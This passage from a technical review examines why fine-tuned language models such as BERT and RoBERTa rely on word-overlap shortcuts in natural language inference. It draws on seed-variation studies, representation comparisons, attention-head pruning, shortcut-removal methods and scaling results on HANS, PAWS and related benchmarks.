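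A similar doubt applies to MNLI, where the larger region averaged 84.4% and the smaller one 83.9%. The regions might therefore separate generally better models from worse ones. However, Juneja and colleagues point out that models with higher MNLI accuracy tended to do worse on heuristic-inconsistent constituent pairs, which general quality would not explain. They also measured the gaps and the MNLI accuracies on the same validation set, which may have exaggerated the relationship between them.

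The regions containing the two groups of models are separated by higher loss only along straight lines. Juneja and colleagues found curved paths between the two kinds of model along which MNLI loss stayed nearly constant, while loss on the lexical overlap pairs rose and fell. Training on MNLI therefore does not favour either end of such a path, even though the models there behave differently on HANS. This fits the conjecture that the choice is arbitrary, but not the idea that the minima are completely isolated.

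Two further experiments suggest that the regions depend on how researchers train the model. When Juneja and colleagues trained the classifier alone before fine-tuning the whole network, the gaps between BERT models shrank and the clear division disappeared. There is a single best solution when only the classifier is trained, so every run began full fine-tuning from roughly the same place. But accuracy on the lexical overlap pairs changed only slightly, so the models still relied on the heuristic. RoBERTa, which was pretrained for longer, showed no clear groups and did significantly better on those pairs.

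### Where the networks diverge

The loss surface shows that two models differ but not which parts of them differ. To find those parts, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) compared models layer by layer in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*. They used the ten models from the 100-run study with the highest accuracy on heuristic-inconsistent lexical overlap pairs and the ten with the lowest.

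One method, stitching, tests whether two models represent sentences in the same way at a given depth. A sentence pair runs through the early layers of one model, and the output goes directly into the later layers of another. If the representations match, the combined network should be about as accurate on MNLI as either original. Joining models at an early layer reduced accuracy very little, whether they were two high scorers, two low scorers, or one of each. Once more than about 75% of the layers came from the first model, combining a high scorer with a low scorer reduced accuracy substantially, while combining two models from the same group still had almost no effect.

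The second method, centred kernel alignment (CKA), does not require the combined network to perform a task. It compares the patterns of activity that the same sentences produce in two models. If $A_{fg}$ is the matrix of covariances between the activations of models $f$ and $g$ at the chosen layers, the score is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(f,g)=\frac{\lVert A_{fg}\rVert_F^2}{\lVert A_{ff}\rVert_F\,\lVert A_{gg}\rVert_F},$$

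where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Higher scores mean more similar representations. CKA also separated the two groups in the late layers, and a distance calculated from it across all layers placed them in two distinct clusters.

Brown and colleagues conclude that all the models build generally useful features in their early layers and diverge only near the end. Both methods needed only MNLI sentences, so they can reveal a difference between models before anyone has built a test like HANS, but they would not show which model was better or what rule it followed. Brown and colleagues compared only the two extremes and did not test whether their measures could sort all 100 models into groups.

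### Pretraining is another source of chance

Every model in the 100-run study began with the same pretrained weights. McCoy, Min and Linzen expected even more variation if researchers repeated the pretraining as well, and recent work on other tasks supports this.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities. The runs differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between lines joining cities. Each fine-tuning example used four cities from the Americas or four from the rest of the world, and the test mixed the two groups. Test accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, although the models' final pretraining losses were all within 5% of each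 other.

Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of these models with 14 seeds each and found that the fine-tuning seed mattered much less than the pretraining seed, except for models of middling quality. BERT may be similarly middling on lexical overlap, where the fine-tuning seed alone made a large difference.

They also showed that the models' internal representations caused the difference. Training two poor models to imitate a good model's representations raised their test accuracy to 27% and 28%, while training them to imitate its outputs left them at about 7%. A similar experiment worked on Pythia-160M, a small language model with ten public versions that differ only in their pretraining seed. On questions that required combining two facts, the worst version improved from 22% to 40% after imitating layer 10 of a better version. Imitating layer 2 added nothing beyond the benefit of keeping the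 model close to its original representations. The important differences were in the later layers, as in the comparison of BERT models.

Larger models may vary less, at least in pretraining. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word predictions of models that differed only in their seed. The predictions diverged partway through training, then slowly became more alike again in larger models but not in the smallest. This is limited evidence because, as with BERT, models that agree on ordinary text can still follow different rules on unusual sentences.

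### What one run can show

An in-distribution score does not show which rule a model learned. The best model in the smaller MNLI region scored about 84.2%, well within the range of scores in the larger region. Stable accuracy across runs does not show which rule was learned either. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports that accuracy over five seeds had a standard deviation of about 0.3 points on QQP, compared with 4.3 on RTE, a much smaller NLI dataset. But training on QQP also produces models that fail on PAWS.

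A single run on HANS can be misleading. If scores on lexical overlap have a standard deviation of 12 points across runs, the difference between two runs of the same recipe has a standard deviation of about 17. So a new method that beats the old one by 15 points, with one run of each, might be no better. Averaging ten runs reduces the standard error of each method's score to about 4 points. For subsequences, where the standard deviation is 2 points, even one run gives a fair idea of how BERT behaves.

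In newer experiments, scores were also stable in-distribution but unstable out-of-distribution. Ravuru and Srivastava used three seeds to train BERT with a method intended to reduce its reliance on shortcuts. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.3 points on MNLI and 4.1 on HANS. For RoBERTa with ordinary fine-tuning, the standard deviation on HANS was 1.4, which fits the absence of clear groups among RoBERTa models.

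Few researchers repeat such comparisons on large models because fine-tuning them is expensive, as *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compared three seeds on a 35-billion-parameter model, though not to study word overlap. Accuracy varied by 7.7 points between seeds, a larger difference than any tested change to the data or training recipe produced. Yet in all three runs the model reasoned entirely in Greek, as it was trained to do. As with BERT, the seed greatly affected some behaviours but had almost no effect on others.

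## What happens inside a model that uses word overlap?

*The Heuristic Core* (Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen, 2024) identified a small set of attention heads that BERT uses both when it follows the lexical overlap heuristic and when it overcomes it. The heuristic therefore does not seem to have its own part of the network that researchers could simply remove. Removing three of these heads cut BERT's accuracy on subject-object swaps from 86.7% to 3.6%, but its accuracy on MNLI by only about three points. The experiment provides much less evidence about the subsequence heuristic, because it focused on constructions that BERT had at least partly learned.

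### Cutting a model down

The base version of BERT has 12 layers. Each contains 12 attention heads, which move information between word positions, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately. Bhaskar and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI with five passes through the data, then froze its weights. They then searched for subnetworks, sets of heads and feed-forward layers that could reproduce the full model's answers on their own.

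The search gave each component a mask value, with 1 meaning "keep" and 0 meaning "remove". Gradient descent cannot adjust a yes-or-no choice, so they let the values vary between 0 and 1 and applied a cut-off at the end. The quantity to minimise was

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(z)+\lambda_1(t-s)+\lambda_2(t-s)^2.$$

Here $z$ is the set of mask values, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(z)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the subnetwork's predicted probabilities are from the full model's. The fraction of components removed so far is $t$, and the target fraction, called the sparsity, is $s$. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ change during the search to push $t$ towards $s$. Minimizing the divergence favors subnetworks that match the full model's predictions, even when those predictions are wrong.

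To remove a component, the researchers replaced its output with its average over the training data, a technique called mean ablation. Later layers still receive a typical value from that component, but it carries no information about the sentences being processed.

They ran the search with 12 random seeds at 50% sparsity and 12 at 70%. The seeds affected only the pruning, so all 24 subnetworks come from one fine-tuned model. That model was unusually good at rejecting subject-object swaps. It rejected 86.7% of them, while the best of the 100 models in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, all trained for three passes over the data, rejected 66%.

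The main analysis used four heuristic-inconsistent constructions from HANS. The swaps and sentences with a prepositional phrase after the subject test lexical overlap. The other two constructions test the constituent heuristic, with a hypothesis that is a clause from the premise. The clause follows "if" in one construction and a verb like "believed" in the other. For example, the premise "The lawyers believed that the tourists shouted" is paired with the hypothesis "The tourists shouted".

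### Competing subnetworks or a shared core

Research on grokking offers one possible explanation for late generalisation. In grokking, a small network trained on a toy algorithmic problem fits its training examples early but gets new examples right only much later, often suddenly. Researchers have explained this as a competition between a dense subnetwork that memorises the examples and a sparse one that computes the general solution. The network eventually switches to the sparse one. BERT's accuracy curves look similar during fine-tuning, since its MNLI accuracy levels off well before its HANS accuracy starts to rise.

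If the same explanation held for BERT, the subnetworks that follow the heuristic and those that generalise should consist of different heads, and the model's effective size should fall as it begins to generalise. Bhaskar and colleagues define effective size as the size of the smallest subnetwork whose accuracy on a given dataset is within three points of the full model's.

Their alternative is that BERT first learns a core of heads that compute simple features, and later adds heads that build on the core's output. In that case the two kinds of subnetwork should share heads, and effective size should rise.

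### Nine heads in every subnetwork

At 50% sparsity, the 12 subnetworks all scored within about three points of the full model on MNLI, but they differed greatly on HANS. Accuracy on clauses after "if" ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%, compared with 33.0% for the full model. The subnetwork that scored 50.2% on these clauses scored only 19.5% on subject-object swaps, while another scored 41.4% on the swaps but only 18.0% on the "if" clauses. Pruning had evidently removed different things from each subnetwork, although the differences did not show up in MNLI accuracy.

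At 70% sparsity, the subnetworks got almost none of the four constructions right but still scored 74 to 76% on MNLI, slightly better than the 72% of the 2019 bag-of-words model. BERT apparently needs little more than shallow features for most of its performance on MNLI.

Nine attention heads appeared in all 24 subnetworks. If each of the 12 subnetworks at 70% sparsity had kept a random 30% of BERT's 144 heads, the expected number common to all of them would have been

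$$144\times0.3^{12}\approx 0.00008.$$

The subnetworks were likely to share more heads than random choice would produce, because every search was set up to imitate the same model on the same task and would probably keep its most useful heads. Still, the result contradicts the idea of separate subnetworks. The heads that appeared most often in the heuristic-following subnetworks also tended to appear most often in the partly generalising ones, with a rank correlation of 0.82.

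Measurements of effective size support the same conclusion. Bhaskar and colleagues pruned checkpoints saved during fine-tuning and found that the subnetwork size needed to match BERT on MNLI stayed roughly constant, while the size needed on the HANS constructions rose steeply once BERT began to generalise. Some rise on HANS was almost inevitable, because BERT gets nearly every pair wrong before it generalises, and a few components that always predict "entailment" can match that performance. A mixture that gives MNLI and HANS equal weight is a fairer test, since a subnetwork then has to do well on ordinary pairs from the start. Effective size rose on the mixture too, whereas a switch to a sparser solution would have reduced it.

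The same nine heads were already present in the subnetworks taken from the last checkpoint before BERT started to generalise. Four of them attend to words that occur in both the premise and the hypothesis. Given "The doctor advised the president" and "The president advised the doctor", such a head links the two occurrences of "doctor" even though their positions differ. Some other heads in the lower layers attend to the previous or next word. Heads in the upper layers often attend to the marker that separates the two sentences, perhaps to collect information from the whole pair. Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge that attention patterns can mislead, so they also tested what happens without these heads.

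### Taking the heads out

Removing the three lower-layer heads with the largest effects made BERT less likely to reject invalid hypotheses. If the nine heads simply carried the heuristic, removing them should have made BERT more likely to reject those hypotheses.

| Heads removed | MNLI | Subject-object swap | Prepositional phrase | Clause after "if" | Clause after "believed" etc. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
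| None | 83.3% | 86.7% | 73.5% | 33.0% | 33.4% |
| One head outside the core (average) | 83.2% | 86.2% | 73.1% | 33.5% | 34.1% |
| Layer 2, head 5 | 83.4% | 70.3% | 58.6% | 28.5% | 23.6% |
| Layer 3, head 7 | 83.5% | 68.6% | 60.2% | 28.2% | 23.0% |
| Layer 4, head 0 | 82.9% | 45.4% | 41.8% | 21.2% | 12.7% |
| All three of these | 80.4% | 3.6% | 11.1% | 20.1% | 4.7% |
| Layer 10, head 10 | 81.5% | 84.7% | 72.2% | 41.1% | 38.7% |

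Removing head 0 of layer 4 almost halved accuracy on the swaps but barely affected it on MNLI. With all three heads removed, BERT accepted 96.4% of the swaps, like a model that had never learned to tell subject from object.

This is probably because a model has to match words to reach the right answer as well as the wrong one. To reject "The president advised the doctor", it has to find the doctor and the president in the premise and then detect that they have changed roles. A model that stops after finding them treats the sentences as a perfect match and answers "entailment", but a model that can't find them can't compare their roles, however good its knowledge of grammar. On this account, the core heads match the words, and the heads that BERT later starts using compare the roles.

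This does not fully explain why the damaged model predicts "entailment" instead of guessing. Enough of the matching may survive to support the heuristic, since four core heads attend to repeated words and removing three heads leaves at least one of them. Bhaskar and colleagues did not test this possibility.

The paper describes the combined effect of the three heads as superadditive, meaning that removing them together causes a larger loss than the sum of the losses from removing each one separately. This holds for the swaps, where the separate losses add up to 75.8 points and the joint loss is 83.1, but not for clauses after "if", where the separate losses add up to 21.1 points and the joint loss is 12.9. The evidence that later heads depend on the core is therefore stronger for lexical overlap than for constituents.

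Removing head 10 of layer 10 improved accuracy on "if" clauses by 8.1 points and on clauses after verbs by 5.4, but lowered MNLI accuracy by 1.8 points. Removing head 11 of layer 8 produced smaller gains of 4.6 and 0.7 points and a slightly larger MNLI drop of 2.3 points. These upper-layer heads behave more as if they carry the heuristic, though removing either one would still leave most of the constituent errors.

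The three most important heads are in layers 2 to 4, which fits the earlier finding by Brown and colleagues that good and bad BERT models have interchangeable early layers and diverge near the end. Both kinds of model may match words early on but differ in what their later layers do with the matches. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) describes a similar division in image models. Earlier blocks contributed most to encoding the misleading feature and later blocks contributed most to losing the correct one, but neither process was confined to a single layer.

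### Paraphrases, RoBERTa and GPT-2

Bhaskar and colleagues repeated the analysis with a BERT model fine-tuned on QQP. This model correctly classified 14.8% of the non-paraphrases in PAWS. Eight heads appeared in every subnetwork, and five of those also belonged to the MNLI core. Head 0 of layer 4 again mattered most. Without it, accuracy on the PAWS pairs fell to 3.3%, while accuracy on QQP fell only from 91.2% to 90.2%.

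Two models fine-tuned on different tasks would be unlikely to use so many of the same heads by chance, which suggests that these heads could already match words before fine-tuning. Bhaskar and colleagues raise this possibility but leave it open. It would help explain why BERT learns the heuristic from so few examples, often even when the examples are balanced. *The Anxiety of Influence* (2026) describes "Bloom filter" heads, which respond to any word that has occurred before. This kind of matching has many uses besides NLI, so a model could well learn it from ordinary text.

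The results for RoBERTa were similar but milder. The full model rejected 99.4% of the swaps, and its subnetworks at 50% sparsity rejected between 46.0% and 87.0%. Eleven attention heads appeared in every subnetwork. Removing the most influential one, head 11 of layer 6, lowered accuracy by 9.6 points on the swaps and by 19.3 points on prepositional phrases. RoBERTa may have more ways to find matching words and so depend less on any single head.

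GPT-2, which reads from left to right, fits the account less well. The small version generalised so poorly that after ten passes through MNLI it exceeded 30% accuracy on only one heuristic-inconsistent construction, clauses after "if". Sparser subnetworks did better on this construction on average, with 33.9% at 60% sparsity against 26.9% at 40%. They did worse on two constructions where the heuristic gives the right answer, including a subsequence construction with a relative clause attached to the object, where average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 85.3%. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that GPT-2's core also contains heuristics for spotting contradiction, which would lower its accuracy on valid hypotheses. They could not explain all the results, and removing any one of the shared heads had almost no effect on the relative-clause pairs.

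### Why subsequences are missing

None of the four constructions in the main analysis tests the subsequence heuristic. Bhaskar and colleagues chose them because BERT generalised best to them, and they report that accuracy never rose much on the HANS constructions they left out of their training curves. Their method is for explaining how a model overcomes a heuristic, so it is of little use where the model never does.

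The account still suggests a reason for the failure on subsequences. With "The senator near the lawyer danced" and "The lawyer danced", the model can easily match the words and their order, but it must also determine that "the lawyer" is not the subject of "danced" in the first sentence. BERT may never use heads that apply this information to inference, which would leave it with only the core. Nobody has yet shown this by pruning or ablation.

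Probing gives more direct evidence that fine-tuned models represent subsequence matches. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) trained small classifiers, called probes, to recover information about overlap and subsequences from a model's internal representations. The probes recovered this information more easily after the model was fine-tuned on MNLI than before. They recovered it more easily still from models trained with methods meant to discourage the heuristic, even though those models did better on heuristic-inconsistent HANS pairs from the lexical overlap set. This would make sense if a model needs information about overlap to compare the sentences, even when it correctly rejects an invalid hypothesis.

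The link does not always hold. *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) found the same increase for most methods, but one, DCT, made the information harder to extract. Probes also show only that information is present, and a model may not use it.

The largest model Bhaskar and colleagues tested was about the size of BERT-base, and they caution that models with 7 billion parameters or more may generalise in a different way.

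### Which shortcuts can be removed

Other shortcuts can be traced clearly to specific components. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews after inserting one actor's name in a small share of the positive reviews and another's in some of the negative ones. The model learned to judge reviews partly by the name. To find out how, the researchers replaced the name with a neutral one, recorded the activity of each component, and copied that activity into the model while it processed the original review. A few attention heads in the last layers had the largest direct effect on the answer. These heads attended to the name and pushed the model towards a label before it had processed the whole review.

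When the researchers switched these heads off, misleading names lowered accuracy by an average of 6 points instead of 30. Accuracy on reviews with their original names changed by less than one point. An actor's name is irrelevant to whether a review is positive, so the model loses no useful information when it stops using the name. Word overlap is relevant to entailment, which probably explains why a similar intervention had the opposite effect on BERT. Eshuijs and colleagues studied only names and do not claim that other shortcuts work the same way.

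A model's use of memorised test answers can also be separated from its other processing. In *Establishing Trustworthy LLM Evaluation via Shortcut Neuron Analysis* (2025), patching about 5,000 neurons (1.4% of those in Llama2-7B and 1.1% in Mistral-7B) lowered the accuracy of contaminated models to roughly that of uncontaminated ones. Patching barely affected the uncontaminated models.

Ravuru and Srivastava removed the directions in BERT's representations that corresponded to the nine surface patterns it exploited, including lexical overlap. BERT's accuracy fell by about 15 points on MNLI and from 80.1% to 62.6% on SNLI. In RoBERTa, which exploited only six patterns, SNLI accuracy fell by two points. The drop in BERT's accuracy can't be attributed to overlap alone, because the erasure also covered other patterns such as negation, but it fits the view that the model uses some of the same information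 to do the task properly.

Pruning individual weights instead of whole heads has produced an apparent counterexample. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *A Win-win Deal*, learned a mask over the 84 million weights in BERT's transformer layers, using extra training data in which overlap did not predict the label. Removing between 20% and 70% of the weights from a fine-tuned BERT left subnetworks that scored nearly 100% on HANS and close to the full model on MNLI. They also found subnetworks with very high HANS accuracy in a BERT that had never been fine-tuned.

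Choosing which of 84 million weights to keep is itself a powerful form of training, and in this experiment the choice used the kind of data that ordinary fine-tuning lacks, so the result does not show that BERT contained a finished solution all along. When Liu and colleagues pruned with MNLI data and the ordinary training objective, the improvement on HANS was small. Bhaskar and colleagues avoided masks over individual weights for the related reason that they can produce subnetworks that behave quite unlike the original model.

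A more serious challenge comes from recent work on larger models. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, examined the change that fine-tuning makes to each weight matrix, and split it into components ordered by size:

$$W_{\text{fine-tuned}}-W_{\text{base}}=\sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top},\qquad \sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$$

Each term is a simple pattern of weight changes, and $\sigma_i$ is its strength. The method keeps only the strongest patterns and adds them back to the original weights without further training. The best settings kept between 5% and 20% of the patterns. The experiments covered Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters and Gemma-3-1B, on four datasets including MNLI and QQP. In every case, the accuracy gap between examples that fit the shortcut and examples that contradict it shrank by at least 23%, while overall accuracy fell by less than two points.

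Sun and Troitskii propose that fine-tuning stores broadly useful patterns in the strongest components and shortcuts in the weaker ones. This is compatible with a shared core, because their method edits only what fine-tuning added. Any word-matching heads from pretraining would survive, and the model might lose only part of the connection between a match and the answer "entailment". But they did not examine individual heads or test on HANS, and they acknowledge that on MNLI and QQP some of the improvement may come from the model moving back towards its pretrained state.

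## Do larger models and longer fine-tuning remove the heuristic?

Larger models and longer fine-tuning weaken the lexical overlap heuristic and nearly remove it in RoBERTa-large, which classified 96% of the lexical overlap pairs in HANS correctly after six passes through MNLI. The gains on subsequences and on PAWS were much smaller, and some of the apparent improvement in smaller models comes from how researchers measured it. These results date from 2020 to 2022 and concern encoders, models like BERT that read a whole input and output a label. The largest had about 355 million parameters, far fewer than today's generative models.

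### Learning from the exceptions

Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, asked why pretrained models do better on HANS than models trained from scratch. They fine-tuned each model for 20 epochs (passes through the training data) with five random seeds and kept the version that scored best on in-distribution data.

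| Model | Pretraining text | MNLI | HANS | PAWS, after training on QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, random weights | None | 67.9% | 49.9% | 40.6% |
| BERT-base | 16 GB | 84.5% | 62.5% | 36.1% |
| BERT-large | 16 GB | 86.2% | 71.4% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 160 GB | 87.4% | 74.1% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 160 GB | 89.1% | 77.1% | 39.5% |

One possible explanation is that pretraining teaches a model enough grammar to handle constructions that the fine-tuning data lacks. Tu and colleagues propose instead that pretrained models are better at learning from the few training pairs that contradict the heuristic. By their count, MNLI has 727 non-entailed pairs in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. (McCoy and colleagues counted 261, so the two studies presumably matched words differently.)

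To test whether pretraining alone explained the results, researchers ranked MNLI's non-entailed pairs by overlap and removed increasing numbers of them, starting with those with the highest overlap. If it did, accuracy on HANS should have stayed the same, but it fell for every model. With 6.4% of the training data removed, most pretrained models scored close to 50%. Removing the same number of random pairs did not cause a similar drop.

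However, 6.4% of MNLI is about 25,000 pairs, so the largest cut also removed many pairs with only partial overlap. Without them, partial overlap predicts entailment more reliably. The experiment therefore shows that models need non-entailed pairs with high overlap, but not how much the 727 direct counterexamples contribute by themselves.

The counterexamples also take longer to learn. BERT-base's accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three epochs, while its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Its loss on non-entailed training pairs with at least 80% overlap took more than 15 epochs to approach zero. Researchers who stop training when in-distribution accuracy levels off will therefore often stop too early. The late rise fits Bhaskar and colleagues' finding that BERT's effective size grows as it generalises.

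Performance on PAWS improved much less, although QQP contains 247 counterexamples, counted the same way. Tu and colleagues think models need more examples to learn the patterns in PAWS. When they fine-tuned models directly on about 12,000 pairs from either test set, the models quickly reached 100% on HANS but had difficulty reaching 90% on PAWS. PAWS sentences are longer, averaging 20.7 words to HANS's 9.2, and have more complex structures. For example, one pair consists of the question "What's classy if you're poor, but trashy if you're rich?" and the same question with "poor" and "rich" swapped.

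### Training on several tasks at once

Tu and colleagues also tried multi-task learning, which trains one shared encoder on several datasets, with a separate classifier for each. Adding SNLI, QQP and PAWS to MNLI raised BERT-base's accuracy on HANS from 62.5% to 68.2%, but made no significant difference to RoBERTa-base's. Adding MNLI, SNLI and HANS to QQP raised accuracy on PAWS from 36.1% to 45.9% for BERT-base and from 42.6% to 51.7% for RoBERTa-base.

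The HANS pairs, which teach a model not to rely on overlap, explain little of the improvement on PAWS. Leaving them out lowered BERT-base's accuracy by only 0.6 points, while leaving out MNLI lowered it by 3.6. Removing 228 counterexamples from QQP had a much larger effect, lowering accuracy on PAWS from 45.9% to 38.2%. Removing 228 random QQP pairs lowered it only to 44.3%. The extra tasks therefore helped mainly by making BERT better at learning from the counterexamples in QQP. The QQP experiment is stronger evidence for this explanation than the MNLI experiment, because it removed fewer than one pair in a thousand.

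### One epoch against six

Bandel and colleagues tested how model size and fine-tuning time affect reliance on overlap in NLI, paraphrase detection and reading comprehension. They fine-tuned each model six times and reported the median result after one and six epochs. Their HEUR score measures this reliance as accuracy on heuristic-consistent examples minus accuracy on heuristic-inconsistent ones, so a model that always follows the heuristic scores 100.

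For reading comprehension, they built a test set called ALSQA from SQuAD 2.0, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages, including questions the passages do not answer. Crowdworkers took questions that shared few words with the passage and rewrote them to share many, without changing their meaning. In one passage, Edward the Confessor makes a man named Ralph an earl, and the question is "Who made Edward the Confessor into an Earl?" The passage does not answer this, but a model that relies on overlap would treat the question as answerable. ALSQA has 365 questions, about half of them answerable.

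In the table, each pair of accuracies gives the heuristic-consistent examples first. ELECTRA is another pretrained encoder.

| Test set | Model | Accuracies, one epoch | HEUR | Accuracies, six epochs | HEUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, lexical overlap | BERT-base | 97.3% / 3.6% | 93.7 | 62.0% / 43.5% | 18.5 |
| HANS, lexical overlap | BERT-large | 91.1% / 27.6% | 63.5 | 82.6% / 68.0% | 14.6 |
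| HANS, lexical overlap | RoBERTa-base | 99.4% / 9.7% | 89.7 | 98.0% / 76.8% | 21.2 |
| HANS, lexical overlap | RoBERTa-large | 99.8% / 81.4% | 18.4 | 99.6% / 92.4% | 4.2 |
| PAWS | RoBERTa-base | 93.7% / 9.3% | 84.4 | 90.1% / 21.9% | 68.2 |
| PAWS | RoBERTa-large | 95.0% / 19.0% | 76.0 | 94.8% / 23.9% | 70.9 |
| PAWS | ELECTRA-large | 98.4% / 23.9% | 74.5 | 93.7% / 42.0% | 51.7 |
| ALSQA | ELECTRA-base | 90.8% / 53.7% | 37.1 | 90.5% / 54.6% | 35.9 |
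| ALSQA | ELECTRA-large | 89.5% / 71.4% | 18.1 | 91.1% / 72.3% | 18.8 |

In-distribution scores hardly reflected these changes. After one epoch, RoBERTa-large beat RoBERTa-base by only 1.9 points on MNLI, but its HEUR score was 71 points lower. The benefits also varied by dataset. Longer training barely changed the results on ALSQA, and after six epochs RoBERTa-large had a slightly worse HEUR score on PAWS than RoBERTa-base.

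Bandel and colleagues suspect that the advantage of larger models exists before fine-tuning. They used three GPT-2 models to rank 3,000 sentences from new Wikipedia articles by probability, then measured the perplexity of BERT and RoBERTa on those sentences. Lower perplexity means better word prediction. From the base to the large version of RoBERTa, perplexity fell by 8% on the most probable fifth of the sentences and by 33% on the least probable fifth. For BERT, it fell by 4% and 15%. Larger models may therefore learn more from rare material, including rare counterexamples. The evidence is indirect, because the experiment did not involve overlap. There was also less room to improve on the probable sentences, where the base models' perplexity was already about 2.5 and the minimum is 1.

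### A smaller bias without better discrimination

BERT-base's average accuracy over the two halves of HANS rose only from about 50% to 53%, even though its HEUR score fell by 80%. The model had stopped favouring "entailment" without learning to tell valid hypotheses from invalid ones.

The algebra shows how this can happen. Let $a$ be accuracy on the heuristic-consistent half of HANS, where the right answer is "entailment", and $b$ accuracy on the other half, where it is "non-entailment". The model answers "entailment" on a share $a$ of the first half and $1-b$ of the second. Because the halves are equal in size, its overall share of "entailment" answers is

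$$\frac{a+(1-b)}{2}=\frac{1+(a-b)}{2}=\frac{1+\mathrm{HEUR}}{2},$$

with HEUR written as a fraction. On HANS, HEUR therefore depends only on how often a model answers "entailment", regardless of whether those answers are right. A perfect model scores 0, and so does a coin flip. A measure of discrimination has to compare how often the model accepts valid and invalid hypotheses:

$$D=a-(1-b)=a+b-1.$$

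A model that cannot tell them apart has $D=0$, and a perfect model has $D=1$, or 100 points. The two measures lead to different conclusions when applied to Bandel and colleagues' medians. The results are approximate because the two medians for a model may come from different runs.

| Model | HEUR, one epoch → six | $D$ in points, one epoch → six | Average accuracy, one epoch → six |
|---|---|---|---|
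| BERT-mini | 91.3 → 28.4 | −1.1 → −1.0 | 49.5% → 49.5% |
| BERT-base | 93.7 → 18.5 | 0.9 → 5.5 | 50.5% → 52.8% |
| BERT-large | 63.5 → 14.6 | 18.7 → 50.6 | 59.4% → 75.3% |
| RoBERTa-base | 89.7 → 21.2 | 9.1 → 74.8 | 54.6% → 87.4% |
| RoBERTa-large | 18.4 → 4.2 | 81.2 → 92.0 | 90.6% → 96.0% |

After six epochs, BERT-base accepted 62.0% of the valid hypotheses and 56.5% of the invalid ones. BERT-mini, with 11 million parameters, accepted slightly more of the invalid ones, yet its HEUR score had fallen by more than two-thirds. RoBERTa-base and BERT-base had similar HEUR scores after six epochs, but only RoBERTa-base had learned to separate most of the pairs. There is therefore good evidence that longer training reduces reliance on the heuristic in the larger models and RoBERTa-base. For the smaller BERT models, these results mostly show a change in how often they answer "entailment".

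### Which changes to the model helped

Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers avoided this problem in *Generalization in NLI* by using average accuracy on HANS as their main measure. They compared encoders of different sizes and trained each one with both the standard trainer from a widely used software library and their own program.

| Model | Parameters | HANS, library trainer | HANS, own trainer |
|---|---|---|---|
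| BERT-tiny | 4.4 million | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| BERT-medium | 41.7 million | 51.0% | 52.0% |
| BERT-base | 110 million | 54.0% | 69.0% |
| BERT-large | 340 million | 72.0% | 77.8% |
| ALBERT-base | 11 million | 66.6% | 69.2% |
| ALBERT-large | 17 million | 70.6% | 70.5% |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 million | 73.1% | 77.7% |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 80.0% | 82.1% |

Within the BERT family, size made almost no difference up to BERT-medium but a large difference beyond it. Across families, however, parameter count predicts performance poorly. ALBERT, which reuses the same parameters in every layer, did far better than BERT-medium with less than half the parameters. RoBERTa-base roughly matched BERT-large with about a third of the parameters, perhaps because it was pretrained on more text.

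Changing the training program affected BERT-base's accuracy on HANS more than most changes of model did. Accuracy rose from 54% to 69%, while MNLI accuracy stayed at about 84%. The architecture was the same, and the paper does not isolate the cause. This is a reason not to treat Bandel and colleagues' result for BERT-base as a fixed limit. The same model averaged 75.8% on the lexical overlap pairs in Tu and colleagues' experiments, so it can learn to discriminate under some training recipes.

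The architectural changes that Bhargava and colleagues tried did not help. Siamese networks encode the premise and hypothesis separately, which was meant to make the model learn more abstract patterns instead of matching individual words. They scored between 51% and 53% on HANS and no more than 79% on MNLI. Adapters are small trainable layers added to a network whose pretrained weights stay fixed, in the hope of preserving its knowledge of language. With adapters, RoBERTa-base scored 57.2% on HANS, compared with 73.1% for ordinary fine-tuning, although its MNLI accuracy was only about a point lower. HEX, a method that tries to remove from BERT's output whatever a simple word-based model can represent, scored 50.6% on HANS and 56.3% on MNLI. The adapter and HEX results come from single runs.

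Another experiment by Bhargava and colleagues shows that a model's preference for "entailment" need not come from overlap. They took MNLI examples on which BERT and RoBERTa had low confidence and inserted stray characters into 30% of the content words. This reduced the overlap, so the heuristic should have produced fewer "entailment" answers, but BERT's accuracy rose by 18 points on entailed pairs and fell by 29 on contradictions. RoBERTa's rose by 12 points and fell by 8. Bhargava and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to recognise non-entailment from scarce evidence, and that damaging the words made non-entailment even harder to recognise.

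### Subsequences improved least

Of these studies, only the one by Tu and colleagues gives separate subsequence results for ordinary and multi-task fine-tuning. The table shows average accuracy over valid and invalid hypotheses.

| Model and training | Lexical overlap | Constituent | Subsequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, MNLI only | 75.8% | 59.1% | 52.7% |
| BERT-base, multi-task | 89.5% | 61.9% | 53.1% |
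| RoBERTa-base, MNLI only | 88.5% | 70.0% | 63.9% |
| RoBERTa-base, multi-task | 90.3% | 64.8% | 63.5% |

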